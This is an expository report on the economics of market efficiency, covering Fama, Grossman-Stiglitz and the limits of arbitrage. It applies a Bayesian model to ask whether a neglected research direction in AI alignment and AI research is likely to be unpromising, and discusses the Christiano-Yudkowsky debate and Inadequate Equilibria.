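# Conditions for market efficiency and whether research fields meet them

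## What market efficiency means and what it requires

The efficient market hypothesis is the theory that the prices of shares, bonds and other traded assets already reflect the available information about them, so nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on that information. Economists like to explain it with a joke about a banknote. In Malkiel's (2003) version, from *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, a finance professor and a student come across a $100 bill on the ground. The student stops to pick it up, but the professor says not to bother, because a real $100 bill would not be there. The etymologist Barry Popik, in *If it were a real $20 bill, someone would have picked it*, traces the joke in print to a 1984 issue of The Economist. The economist John Kay thinks the professor is mostly right. People rarely drop banknotes, and others soon pick up the ones they do drop,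 so something that looks like a banknote on the pavement is probably litter. Kay calls the hypothesis "90 per cent true" and allows that a few skilled searchers may find the exceptions worth looking for.

The professor's argument that a banknote on the street would already have been picked up depends on the street. People who can recognise a banknote have to walk down it, and they have to be able to pick the note up easily and keep the money. It also helps if any shop will confirm within minutes that the note is real. These conditions hold on a busy pavement but not in a locked courtyard, where a note could lie for years.

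People also apply the pavement argument to research, inferring that a neglected research direction (a line of work with a shared question and method that several people could pursue for years) must be a poor one. This report focuses on AI alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) divides the field into areas that include teaching models objectives that match human ones and supervising models on tasks where people cannot easily check the result directly. Whether the argument applies to such a field depends on what makes it work in finance, which economists have studied for half a century.

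### Prices as a fair game

The standard definition comes from Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He remarked straight away that nobody could test so general a statement, and he gave it content by working with expected returns. For any asset there is some return that investors require for holding it, given its risk. Write Φ for the information available today, and let x be the gap between tomorrow's price and the price that Φ and the required return would lead one to expect. In an efficient market

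E(x | Φ) = 0

which means that the surprise averages zero, whatever today's information happens to be. A sequence of surprises with this property is a "fair game" with respect to the information.

For example, a drug company is awaiting a patent ruling due in a year. Its share will be worth 130 if it wins and 86 if it loses. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value is 108. If investors require a return of 8 per cent a year for this sort of risk, the share trades today at 100. In a year the price will have risen by 30 or fallen by 14. It will then be either 22 above or 22 below the expected 108, so the surprise averages zero.

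Suppose the court then publishes a document that raises the chance of a win to three in four. The expected value becomes 119, so anyone who could still buy at 100 would expect to earn 19 per cent instead of the usual 8. Buyers therefore bid the price up to about 110, where the expected return is 8 per cent again. Trading on a wrong price in this way is arbitrage in the broad sense: it earns the trader a profit and pushes the price towards its correct value. The share can still end at 130 or 86, but nobody can now expect an unusual profit from having read the document.

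Fama concluded that in an efficient market, no trading rule that uses only the information in Φ can have an expected profit above the required return. Large price movements, including crashes, are compatible with this, provided that nobody could have predicted them from Φ. John Cochrane, a finance professor, complains in the Chicago business school's magazine, Chicago Booth, that journalists and critics keep forgetting that efficiency doesn't require prices to foresee the future. He says a trader who made steady profits without risk would be better evidence against efficiency than a crash.

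Whether a market counts as efficient depends heavily on what information Φ includes. Fama sorted the tests of his day by whether they concerned past prices only, all public information, or private information as well. He found no important evidence against efficiency for past prices and public information, and limited evidence against it for private information. Cochrane points out that share prices usually react strongly when inside information comes out, so the information cannot have been fully reflected in the price beforehand. The law restricts insiders from trading on such information.

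Tests of efficiency also have a problem that more data cannot remove. Since x is a deviation from the required return, every test of efficiency also tests a theory of what the required return is. Fama (1991), in the sequel *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, called this the joint-hypothesis problem and concluded that precise inferences about the degree of market efficiency would probably remain impossible. When researchers find a group of shares with unusually high returns, the market may have priced them wrongly, or the shares may carry a risk that the researchers' model leaves out.

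### Conditions that would be enough

Fama's 1970 survey lists three conditions that together guarantee an efficient market: trading costs nothing, all available information is free to every participant, and all participants agree on what that information implies for today's price and the range of future prices. In such a market, no participant has information that others lack, and nothing prevents a trade that would correct a price.

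No real market meets these conditions, but Fama argued that they are sufficient but not necessary for efficiency. High trading costs reduce the number of trades, though the remaining trades can still take place at prices that reflect all the available information. Not every investor needs the information, as long as "sufficient numbers" have ready access to it. Disagreement about what the information implies does not make a market inefficient unless some investors can consistently make better evaluations than those reflected in market prices. Fama called all three potential sources of inefficiency and left the size of their effects as a question for empirical research.

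A price can reflect information that only a minority of traders have. *MOME in Hindsight* (2004), by the law professors Gilson and Kraakman, restates a theory of how this happens that they had published twenty years earlier. Information that every trader has gets into the price at once, because every trade reflects it. Information that is public but technical, such as a footnote in a set of accounts, gets in almost as fast, because professionals trade on it and everyone else deals at the resulting price. Inside information known to very few gets in more slowly, because outsiders have to guess at it from odd movements in price and volume. Facts that nobody knows are the slowest to get in, and a price can capture them only as the rough average of many people's forecasts. In their account, the cost of information largely determines which of these processes is at work, because cheaper information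 spreads more widely.

So not everyone in a market needs to be informed, but enough people must do the work of finding out, and someone has to pay for that work.

### Why being informed must pay

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that prices in a competitive market cannot reveal all information if that information costs money. If they did, each trader who pays for information could stop paying, look at the price, and do just as well, so all of them would stop. The price would then contain no information, and a single trader who bought some would make a large profit, so this situation could not last either.

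Grossman and Stiglitz model a market in which traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one that pays u = θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ by paying a cost c, but ε is random and nobody can learn it. A share λ of traders pay. The rest see only the price, though they know from experience how prices and payoffs are related. They cannot work out θ from the price alone, because the price also depends on the supply of the risky asset, which they do not observe. A high price may reflect a high θ or a small supply.

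As more traders become informed, the advantage of being informed shrinks, and for two reasons. Their buying and selling makes the price track θ more closely, so the others learn more for free. And there are more informed traders to share the gains from dealing with fewer uninformed ones. The share λ therefore rises until the next trader is indifferent between paying and not paying. With normally distributed payoffs and traders of constant risk aversion a, that point comes where

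Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

The left-hand side is the uncertainty of a trader who only watches the price, divided by the uncertainty of a trader who has paid for information. The right-hand side grows with the cost of information. If information costs something, informed traders must therefore know more than can be learned from the price, and the advantage this gives them must be just enough to cover the cost.

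In an invented example, θ and ε each have a variance of 1, so the payoff has a total variance of 2, half of which is discoverable. Risk aversion is 1, the standard deviation of supply is 0.2 and the cost of information is about 0.11, which makes the right-hand side 1.25. A trader who pays for the information is left with a variance of 1, and a trader who only watches the price is left with 1.25. The price therefore reveals three quarters of the discoverable information, and the remaining quarter gives informed traders the advantage that compensates them for the cost. About 35 per cent of traders choose to be informed. If the cost halves, the informed share rises to about 55 per cent and the price reveals about 88 per cent of the discoverable information. If the cost stays at 0.11 and the standard deviation of supply doubles, the informed share doubles to about 69 per cent, but the price is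 exactly as informative as before. The extra fluctuation in supply makes information more profitable, which draws in just enough informed traders to cancel its effect on the price's informativeness.

Grossman and Stiglitz called the outcome an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices are always somewhat wrong, and the people who keep the errors small are rewarded by profiting from them. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this for their model and offered the general version as conjecture. They also said they had not considered whether the resulting amount of information is good for society. A trader's reward for information depends on what other traders do not know, and need not match the information's value to everyone else.

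In his 1991 sequel, Fama conceded that the strict version of his hypothesis is "surely false", since information and trading surely cost something, and he kept it only as a clean benchmark. He took the version he thought economically sensible from Michael Jensen. In that version, prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on one more piece of it no longer exceeds the cost. A market can therefore be efficient even if some mispricing remains, as long as exploiting it would cost at least as much as it would earn.

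One weakness of the 1980 model is that it doesn't explain why supply fluctuates. Without that fluctuation, the price reveals everything and the model has no equilibrium. Later models mostly explained it with "noise traders", people who buy and sell for reasons unconnected with an asset's value. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026), a paper still marked preliminary, derives the same result without noise traders, from the way markets add up opinions.

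When three equally wealthy groups with independent evidence trade an asset that pays 1 or 0, and all have logarithmic utility (a common attitude to risk), the price is the plain average of their probabilities that it pays 1. The price is 0.60 if all three groups put the probability at 60 per cent, and also if they put it at 95, 50 and 35 per cent. But the pooled evidence implies a probability of about 77 per cent in the first case and 91 per cent in the second, and nobody can tell from the price which case it is. Breugem proves that only the constant risk aversion assumed by Grossman and Stiglitz avoids this loss of information, and finds numerically that the loss persists when traders also learn from the price. If that is right, the reward for being informed is more robust than the 1980 paper suggested, and does not depend on the presence of foolish or distracted traders.

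### When the specialists run out of money

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, informed traders invest their own money and the asset pays off one period later. Real arbitrage seldom works this way. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with an almost ideal case, in which two identical contracts on German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is certain to gain 5,000 marks if they can hold both positions to the end. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must immediately pay the exchange 5,000 marks to cover the paper loss. A trader who doesn't have the cash must close the position at a loss, despite being right about the mispricing.

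In Fama's early work, a great many small traders correct a wrong price by each taking a tiny position against it. Shleifer and Vishny object that millions of small traders lack the knowledge to do this. A few specialists do most of the arbitrage, using money from wealthy individuals, banks and endowments that do not understand the trades. These investors cannot tell whether a strategy is sound, so they move their money based on last year's return.

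The model has three periods. The true value of an asset is 1. Specialists know this from the start, and everyone else learns it in the third period, when the price becomes 1. Pessimistic noise traders undervalue the asset by 0.3 in the first period. In the second, they either correct their mistake or undervalue it by 0.4. One unit of the asset is for sale, so its price equals the total money the two groups invest. The specialists start with 0.2 in funds. If they invest all of it in the first period, the price in that period is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9.

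Suppose that pessimism deepens. The price falls, the specialists' holdings lose value, and their investors withdraw money. Shleifer and Vishny set the investors' sensitivity at 1.2, so for every 1 per cent the fund loses on its trades, its resources shrink by 1.2 per cent, with withdrawals making up the extra 0.2. Because the price and the fund's resources each depend on the other, they have to be solved for together, which gives funds of about 0.164 and a price of about 0.764.

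At a price of 0.9 the asset promised a gain of 11 per cent by the third period. At 0.764 it promises 31 per cent, with certainty. This is the moment to buy, and the specialists sell. Their share of the asset drops from 22.2 to 21.4 per cent. The amounts are small because the assumed sensitivity is mild, and the same equations yield other cases:

| What investors do after the loss | Specialists' funds | Price | Share of the asset held |
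|---|---|---|---|
| Make good the loss (sensitivity 0) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 25.0% |
| Add and withdraw nothing (1) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 22.2% |
| Withdraw a little (1.2) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 21.4% |
| Withdraw heavily (2) | 0.120 | 0.720 | 16.7% |

If their backers cover the loss, the specialists buy more as the price falls, as in textbook arbitrage, but if their backers are nervous, the specialists sell a quarter of their holding when the price is lowest.

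The fear of withdrawals affects the price even before anything has gone wrong. If the chance of deeper gloom is above 35 per cent, the specialists, who know the true value, keep some cash in reserve from the start in case they later look wrong and face withdrawals. At 50 per cent they invest only 0.174 of their 0.2, so the first-period price is 0.874 instead of 0.9, which is further from the true value.

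Only the noise traders in this model behave irrationally. An investor who sees a loss cannot tell whether the specialist was unlucky or lacks talent, so it is sensible to move money away from specialists who lose. Shleifer and Vishny considered whether good specialists could prove their ability by offering to share the losses, but thought this unlikely, partly because the specialists may be unable to bear them.

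"The Limits of Arbitrage" acknowledges several limits to its model. Some funds bar withdrawals for a year or more, a diversified fund does not lose on everything at once, and if prices recover gradually, investors who chase returns may even speed the correction by adding money as prices rise. The paper limits its claim to extreme circumstances rather than average efficiency, and it gives an example. When the shares of American commercial banks fell sharply in 1990 and 1991, many investors who looked for cheap shares bought heavily. Prices kept falling, and many of these buyers lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares did very well afterwards, but many of the funds did not survive long enough to profit.

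### Four conditions

Fama's three conditions describe a perfect market. To judge imperfect markets, it is more useful to ask what keeps prices close to true values when information is costly and investors are nervous. These papers suggest four requirements, though none lists them all together.

An efficient market needs many informed actors. Fama requires "sufficient numbers" of investors with ready access to information, and Cochrane likewise derives efficiency from competition, fairly free entry and cheap information. Gilson and Kraakman's professionals set prices despite being a minority, so "many" has to mean that the people who understand an asset have enough money between them to correct its price. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, they know that the asset is worth 1, but they have only 0.2 to invest against a pricing error of 0.3, so they can only narrow the gap.

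For a market to be efficient, trading must be cheap. Fama called trading costs a potential source of inefficiency in 1970 and included them in his 1991 definition of efficiency. In their survey *Limits of Arbitrage*, Gromb and Vayanos (2010) add other obstacles: the risk of holding a position, the expense of short selling (borrowing an asset and selling it, to profit if its price falls), limits on borrowing, and a shortage of capital.

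The stock market offers a fairly direct test of how much such costs matter. Finance researchers have published hundreds of patterns that seem to predict returns. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tracked about 200 of them beyond the data in which they were discovered and found that, on average, 53 per cent of the original return remained. But when Chen and Velikov (2023) took 204 such patterns and allowed for trading costs, decay after publication and modern trading technology, the average expected return fell to 0.04 percentage points a month, or about half a per cent a year. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) lists costs as one of three common explanations for why such patterns persist, along with hidden risks and the frictions that Shleifer and Vishny describe. Still, the first two results fit together best if traders correct prices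 only about as far as is profitable.

Market efficiency also requires profit capture, meaning that the person who was right can keep a worthwhile share of the gain. Grossman and Stiglitz show why this limits how fully the other requirements can be met: each additional informed trader reduces what the rest can earn. If knowledge reached everyone instantly and completely, people would soon stop producing it. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the gain can be lost another way. A specialist values an asset correctly but loses the backers' money in the second period, and has less left to invest when the price recovers.

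Lastly, feedback must be fast. In the three-period model, the problem arises in the middle period, when the specialists are right but their returns don't yet show it. If the truth came out at once, investors could tell skill from luck and would have no reason to withdraw. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on investor withdrawals. Its traders have private information about a distant event but must close their positions before it happens. A trader can expect to profit only if another informed trader is likely to arrive in time and push the price the right way, and that trader depends on the next. When the event is far off, this chain is too uncertain, so nobody acts on the information until the date is close. *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) starts from the observation that arbitrage is cheaper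 for assets that cannot stay mispriced for long.

The markets where professional arbitrageurs work fit this account. In 1997 Shleifer and Vishny found that arbitrage was concentrated in bonds and foreign currency, where a specialist can work out a value with some confidence and realise it quickly, and was much scarcer in shares. Their example of a neglected opportunity is buying shares priced low relative to the book value of the company's assets. This strategy was very likely to beat the market index over five years, but the odds over a single year were only about 60 to 40. A manager with a short track record, whose clients look at the results every year, therefore has good reason to avoid it.

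## What an unworked research direction is evidence of

Someone who thinks of a research direction that nobody is pursuing is in a similar position to the student on the pavement when a colleague says that people would already be working on it if it were any good. The colleague's argument has four steps. If the direction were good, qualified people would notice it. Some of them would be able to pursue it. Those who did could expect a reward. Somebody would therefore be working on it, and since nobody is, the direction is probably poor.

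The first three steps correspond to three of the conditions for an efficient market: many informed actors, few obstacles to acting, and the ability to keep the profits. The argument holds only if all three are met. A field full of excellent judges will still leave good directions unworked if its members cannot get time or money for new work, or if they have funding but get no credit for opening new directions.

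"Good" also has to be defined, because almost any competent research achieves something. Here, a direction is good, or promising, if one more researcher-year is likely to achieve more there than in the directions people already work on. It is unworked if nobody or almost nobody is pursuing it. The inference is then that if a direction is unworked, it is unpromising.

### A researcher's version

The fullest statement of this argument for research is a July 2021 post on the blog Lucky's Notes, by a blogger who works on natural language processing. The post also appears under the *Efficient Market Hypothesis* tag on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. In the post, an open problem that someone could reasonably solve counts as a market inefficiency. A researcher exploits it by solving the problem and publishing, and the opportunity is then gone because nobody else can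 publish the same paper.

The blogger's main example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It beat the previous best results on the field's standard tests, and researchers raced each other to apply it to every important language problem. By the middle of 2019, in the blogger's account, no straightforward application was left untried. The argument's premises all held in this case, because everyone in the field had heard of BERT, anyone could download it, a quick paper earned credit, and the standard tests showed at once whether an application worked.

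The blogger concludes from such cases that, as a rule of thumb, a fairly obvious idea is unlikely to be a real opening if the tools for it have existed for three years or more. The odds are better if the tools are only a few months old, or if the work needs data or resources that nobody else has or a rare combination of insights. The blogger also concedes that the argument is weaker for experts. An outsider who thinks they have found a gap that everyone else missed is almost certainly wrong, but a specialist in an area that only a handful of people understand will keep noticing gaps that nobody has exploited yet.

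Readers disputed the third premise, about reward. The blogger had written that most solvable problems are already solved. One reader replied that people leave most solvable problems alone because solving them brings no benefit. The blogger narrowed the claim to problems that are both solvable and important, and the reader answered that plenty of important problems have no community that cares about them. The blogger then pointed to pandemics, a low-priority subject until COVID-19 raised the payoff and drew in researchers from everywhere. This is accurate, but it supports the reader, since preparing for a pandemic was worth doing before 2020. The blogger also replied that nobody could have known in 2019 which of the countless neglected subjects would turn out to matter. This is a better argument, because most neglected subjects stay unimportant.

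The blogger guesses that if a typical paper at the field's main conferences had never appeared, somebody else would have published something very similar within a year or two. But the blogger also concedes that this is truer of incremental work than of groundbreaking ideas. Neural networks could have taken off sooner, because the tools existed, but before 2010 few people expected them to work. A direction that could occupy several people for years is more like neural networks in 2005 than like another application of BERT in 2019, so the BERT story is only partial evidence about research directions.

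### A price and a head count

The comparison with finance also fails in a more basic way. If a share worth 110 is selling at 100, one trader who knows this and has enough money can buy until the price reaches 110. Everyone else then sees the right price without having to know why it is right. The need for enough money is a real restriction, as Shleifer and Vishny showed, and Franzoni (2026) adds in lecture notes on asset pricing that capital can be slow to move. Still, a single well-funded trader can sometimes correct the price alone.

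A research field divides effort among directions but does not put a price on them. A researcher who takes up an unworked direction raises the number of people on it from zero to one, and if the direction could use thirty, it still needs twenty-nine more. Others benefit from that researcher's judgement only if they hear about it and believe it.

The number of people working on a research direction also carries less information than a price. A price roughly pools the opinions of everyone who trades, but a head count is zero whether a hundred people examined the direction and rejected it or nobody ever thought of it. Research has no equivalent of short selling. A researcher who thinks a popular direction is worthless can decline to work on it, but this has the same effect on the head count as never having considered it.

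The standard of correctness is also different. A price is right if it matches the value of the asset, but whether zero is the right number of people for a research direction depends on what those people would achieve elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first researcher in a new direction would add 6 units of progress, while the next recruit to an established direction would add 8. The new direction is worth something, but nobody should work on it yet. If the established direction then fills up until its next recruit would add only 4, the new direction becomes the better choice, even though it hasn't changed. Effort is well allocated when moving one person between any two directions would gain nothing. But researchers move towards whatever rewards them, which leads to this allocation only if the rewards follow the achievements.

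### How much the empty space should count

The four-step argument reads like a deduction, but each premise is only probable. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns it into an estimate. Let N be the number of people able to judge the direction. If the direction is promising, each of them has a chance s of seeing that it is, a chance c of being able to afford to act, and a chance r of expecting enough reward to act. One person then takes it up with probability s·c·r. If the N people decide independently, the chance that all of them stay away is

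P(unworked | promising) = (1 − s·c·r)^N

The observer also needs a starting estimate that the direction is promising, made before taking the neglect into account, and the chance that an unpromising direction would be unworked. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(promising | unworked) = P(unworked | promising) · P(promising) / P(unworked)

where P(unworked) is the overall chance of finding the direction empty, promising or not.

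In an invented example, the starting estimate that a direction is promising is 20 per cent, and nine in ten unpromising directions are unworked. Fifty people can judge the direction, with s = 0.3 and c = r = 0.5. Each has a 7.5 per cent chance of taking up a promising direction, so the chance that none of them does is 0.925^50, or about 2 per cent. The probability that the direction is promising, given that it is unworked, falls from 20 per cent to 0.02 × 0.2 / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.6 per cent. Here the colleague is right, and the researcher should probably drop the idea.

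Small changes to the assumptions give very different answers:

| Change to the example | Chance that a promising direction is unworked | Chance that an unworked direction is promising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.6% |
| r falls to 0.05 | 69% | 16% |
| N falls to 5 | 68% | 16% |
| s falls to 0.1 and r to 0.15 | 69% | 16% |
| r stays at 0.5, but there is a 40% chance that the whole field shares one blind spot | 41% | 10% |

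If only one person in twenty could expect a sufficient reward, the neglect lowers the estimate from 20 to 16 per cent, which is little reason to drop the direction. A tenfold cut in the number of judges has almost the same effect, because the result depends mainly on the product N·s·c·r, the number of people one would expect to find working on the direction if it were promising. Finding nobody is a bad sign in the original example, where the product is 3.75, but normal in the next three rows, where it is about 0.4.

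The fourth row shows the effect of slow feedback, which has no term of its own in the formula but lowers both s and r. People learn to recognise promising directions by seeing how earlier ones turned out, so s stays low where results take a decade. A reward that arrives in ten years is also worth little to someone whose contract ends in three, which lowers r. The two reductions combine, so cutting s to a third and r to less than a third has as much effect as cutting r alone to a tenth.

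In the last row, people no longer decide independently. There is a 40 per cent chance that they all miss the direction for the same reason, so the chance that a promising direction is unworked is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 41 per cent. With five thousand judges instead of fifty, the estimate would still be 10 per cent.

Coding theory had a blind spot of this sort. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry reliably, and in 1963 Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes, a family of error-correcting codes. For many years afterwards, standard textbooks stated that practical codes were unlikely ever to come close to Shannon's limit. In 1996 David MacKay and Radford Neal showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes comes very close to it, a few years after another design, turbo codes, had done about as well. The field had plenty of qualified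 people, but they shared a belief that there was little to find, and they kept publishing variations on existing codes.

The formula also accounts for the blogger's two qualifications. For an outsider, N is everyone in the field. For a specialist whose work only a handful of people can follow, N is that handful, so an unworked direction is much weaker evidence. The three-year rule reflects how long people have had to act. Suppose the fifty people in the original example took up promising directions at a steady rate over three years, and the figure for unpromising directions stayed at nine in ten. Someone who found nobody working on the direction after three months should still put the chance that it is promising at about 17 per cent. That chance falls to 7 per cent after one year and to 0.6 per cent after three, as in the original example.

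None of this does much to support a neglected direction. Even if promising directions were always unworked, the estimate in the example would rise only to 22 per cent, barely above where it started. The failure of the conditions for efficiency removes an argument against the direction without providing one for it, so the case for the direction has to come from its content.

The exception is a field whose researchers prefer poor directions to good ones, perhaps because poor ones yield easy papers. If people worked on half of all unpromising directions, and r were 0.05, an unworked direction would have a 26 per cent chance of being promising, and neglect would be slight evidence that it was. This is possible, but anyone who relies on it needs some evidence that the field's researchers choose that badly.

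### When everyone draws the inference

The professor can safely leave the banknote alone only because students pick banknotes up. If everyone inferred that an unworked direction must be poor, nobody would look at unworked directions, and the lack of work on them would no longer be evidence that they were poor. The inference therefore becomes less reliable as more people make it, which is the problem Grossman and Stiglitz found with prices. Suppose the inference puts off four in five of the people in the original example before they have looked at the direction. Then s drops from 0.3 to 0.06 in the formula, a promising direction has a 47 per cent chance of being unworked, and the estimate rises from 0.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

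The investing blog The Deep Dish answers a similar complaint about finance by pointing out that people who beat the market are the ones who make it efficient. Nobody should expect to beat it without an edge, meaning information that the price does not yet reflect, but people who have an edge should use it. Applied to research, this means the inference should deter people who have noticed only that nobody is working on a direction, but not those with a new tool, unusual data or a rare combination of skills, which are roughly the exceptions in the Lucky's Notes post. In finance, though, when too few people are looking for mispriced assets, higher profits draw them back. A research field has that correction only if finding an overlooked direction is rewarded.

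Another objection is that people may have tried the direction, failed and published nothing. Ten failed attempts are much stronger evidence against a direction than ten people's lack of interest, but a newcomer cannot tell which happened. Newcomers who assume that nobody has tried will be too hopeful if others have. But if they assume that others must have tried, they may credit the field with checks that nobody made. For example, the blogger mentions many small variations on existing methods that people generally leave untouched because no result would be worth a paper. Even a known failure may be out of date, since an attempt that failed in 2005 for lack of computing power is weak evidence about the same idea today. Asking a few people who have been in the field for a long time is an easy way to find out which of these applies, and their answers may be more informative than any amount of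 reasoning from the lack of papers.

### How thoroughly AI researchers search

In the autumn of 2021, two prominent alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued at length about whether AI would become extremely powerful gradually or in a sudden leap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, began publishing the transcripts that November (MIRI, 2021). They kept returning to how efficient AI research is, and in particular to how often a small group can find a large improvement that everyone else has overlooked, because such finds make a sudden leap more likely.

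Christiano relied on two generalisations that he said hold typically but not always. Giant jumps are rare where many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and many people usually work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. He argued that the leading projects have already made the easy improvements, and that big jumps happen in areas that few people have tried. He thought DeepMind's AlphaGo could improve so much on earlier Go programs because people had invested very little in Go before. He expected such jumps to become smaller as AI grew into a large industry.

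Yudkowsky thought that many more ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had yet to be found. He was less sure that anyone was paying people to look for them rather than to do work with more predictable results. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, and that most were applying existing techniques to another language or adding a small change that beat the record by 1.2 per cent. He said that a much better method could be within reach and people could "go on failing to notice this for arbitrarily long amounts of time".

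He also argued that even financial markets react late, though they have far more participants and lower barriers to entry than AI does. He had been reading about the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande for several weeks before prices fell sharply. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fama's definition rules out only predictable falls, and someone can read about a risk without knowing when it will materialise.

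A new program called EfficientZero gave them a test case. It had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play, and its typical scores were nearly three times those of the previous best method. It built on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict how a game will develop. One addition was to compare the program's predicted next state with the state that actually followed, which gave it much more to learn from than the score alone. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher in the conversation, called this a "super obvious thing to do" and was puzzled that DeepMind had not already tried it. She recalled people discussing the idea in about 2018, so under the three-year rule it should have been a dead end.

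Yudkowsky at first thought EfficientZero's result might refute Christiano's view. Christiano answered that few people had been trying and that the task was worth almost nothing commercially. DeepMind had not built MuZero to learn from so little play, the previous record belonged to a small academic group, and just combining that group's method with MuZero would have beaten it. He said that if DeepMind had put in a similar effort and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress. Yudkowsky replied that if EfficientZero had succeeded because nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years, the decisive step towards very powerful AI might come from a similarly neglected area. Christiano expected that anything close to that step would have drawn far more work than language models had in 2021.

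Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the neglect of a worthless benchmark doesn't show that progress on it is hard. They disagreed about whether high stakes attract enough searchers. In terms of the formula, Christiano thinks money raises N, c and r together until an unworked direction becomes strong evidence. Yudkowsky thinks s can stay low however many people a field employs, and that those people tend to miss the same things, as in the last row of the table.

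The evidence they exchanged did not settle this. Christiano conceded that the transformer was evidence against his view, since it had matched earlier systems on one translation test with roughly a hundredth of the computation, but he thought most other cases supported him. A reader of the transcripts objected that the answer depends on how broadly one defines a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships are included, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. The same problem affects N, which has to count the people able to judge the particular direction, and even a very large field may have few of them.

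Christiano's argument for expecting a crowded field relies on money, so it applies to some alignment research, namely work that also makes AI products better. Where nobody can sell the benefit, even his view gives little reason to take a lack of work on a direction as evidence that it is unpromising.

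## Efficient, inexploitable and adequate: three different claims

People who call a research field efficient may mean that nobody can predict its mistakes, that nobody can easily outdo the people already in it, or that it leaves no important work undone. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when a person can expect to do better than experts and institutions, Yudkowsky (2017) calls these three properties "efficient", "inexploitable" and "adequate". He uses "efficient" as Fama did, for prices whose average movement nobody can predict.

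### Wrong prices that nobody can profit from

Color Labs was a start-up that let people share photos with friends and see other photos taken nearby. It raised $41 million, including $20 million from Sequoia Capital, a prestigious venture capital firm. When the news broke, nearly everyone on the online forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail, and Yudkowsky thought so too. It did fail, and the team of 20 sold themselves to Apple for $7 million. The investors did not get their money back.

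The onlookers couldn't profit from their prediction, because that would have required short selling, and nobody can borrow and sell shares in a private start-up. Yudkowsky therefore calls the market for start-ups inefficient but inexploitable. The failure alone doesn't prove that Sequoia overpaid, because venture investors expect most start-ups to fail and may pay a fair price for a small chance of a huge success. But if Sequoia did overpay, the onlookers had no way to correct the price.

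Yudkowsky's invented town of Boomville shows how such an error persists. It has 100,000 houses, of which 10,000 come up for sale in a year. Twenty thousand fools believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 hedge fund managers see that the local shale-oil business may collapse and bring down house prices. The managers can refuse to buy, but they cannot borrow a house, sell it to one of the fools and buy it back later. The fools bid against each other for the 10,000 houses until half the fools give up, and adding another million pessimists would not change the price.

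The Real Deal's *Is the big rebound in housing rational* (2015) traces the point that a market cannot be efficient without short selling to a 1977 article by the economist Edward Miller. Miller reasoned that investors disagree about a share's value, and if the doubters cannot sell short, only the enthusiasts affect the price. He later gave the example of a company with 10 million shares at $100 each. If every investor holds 100 shares, 100,000 investors can own the whole company. Once more than 100,000 people are enthusiastic about it, they set the price, however many others think the shares are overpriced. Short sellers would change this by supplying extra shares until the enthusiasts had bought all they wanted.

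Tests of Miller's argument using shares have given mixed results. *Divergence of opinions, short sales, and asset prices* reports earlier findings that shares with widely differing forecasts tend to earn low returns afterwards, as expected if enthusiasts had overpriced them. But *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, which separates disagreement from uncertainty, finds that more disagreement is associated with higher returns.

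House prices look inefficient. Case and Shiller (1989), in *The Efficiency of the Market for Single-Family Homes*, studied repeat sales of 39,210 homes in four American metropolitan areas between 1970 and 1986, and found that prices that moved one way in one year tended to move the same way in the next. People free to choose when to buy could profit from this, but a family buying one home can do little to correct prices across a whole market. The lack of short selling may not be the main reason for such patterns. Glaeser and Nathanson (2014), in *Housing Bubbles*, treat it as one of several possible explanations, along with the effort of searching for a house and cheap credit.

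High costs can keep a wrong price from being corrected in the same way. At one point during the 2016 American presidential campaign, prices on the betting site PredictIt implied that Hillary Clinton had a 60 per cent chance of winning, while those on its larger rival Betfair implied 80 per cent. A bet on Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and one on Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair would together have cost 80 cents and paid a dollar if either won. But PredictIt took 10 per cent of profits and 5 per cent of withdrawals and limited each position to $850. Yudkowsky expected to gain little more than $30 after tax from buying Clinton contracts there, which was not worth the trouble. Under the looser definition that Fama took from Jensen, prices only have to be right to within the cost of correcting them, so PredictIt's price might count as efficient. Yudkowsky's terms separate whether a price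 is right from whether anyone can profit if it is wrong.

Miller's argument explains overpricing but not underpricing. Any informed buyer with enough money can buy a house priced far below its value, so Boomville may have many overpriced houses but will have few bargains. A promising research direction that nobody is working on is like a bargain. The lack of short selling may help poor directions stay popular, but something else must explain why a good direction stays neglected, because one enthusiast could start work on it.

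### One unit or two

Yudkowsky illustrates adequacy with his wife's seasonal affective disorder, or winter depression. The standard treatment, 30 minutes a day in front of a 10,000-lux light box, had not helped her. Yudkowsky searched for reports of anyone trying much more light, found none, and strung up about 130 bright LED bulbs around their two-bedroom apartment. He reports that this mostly cured her.

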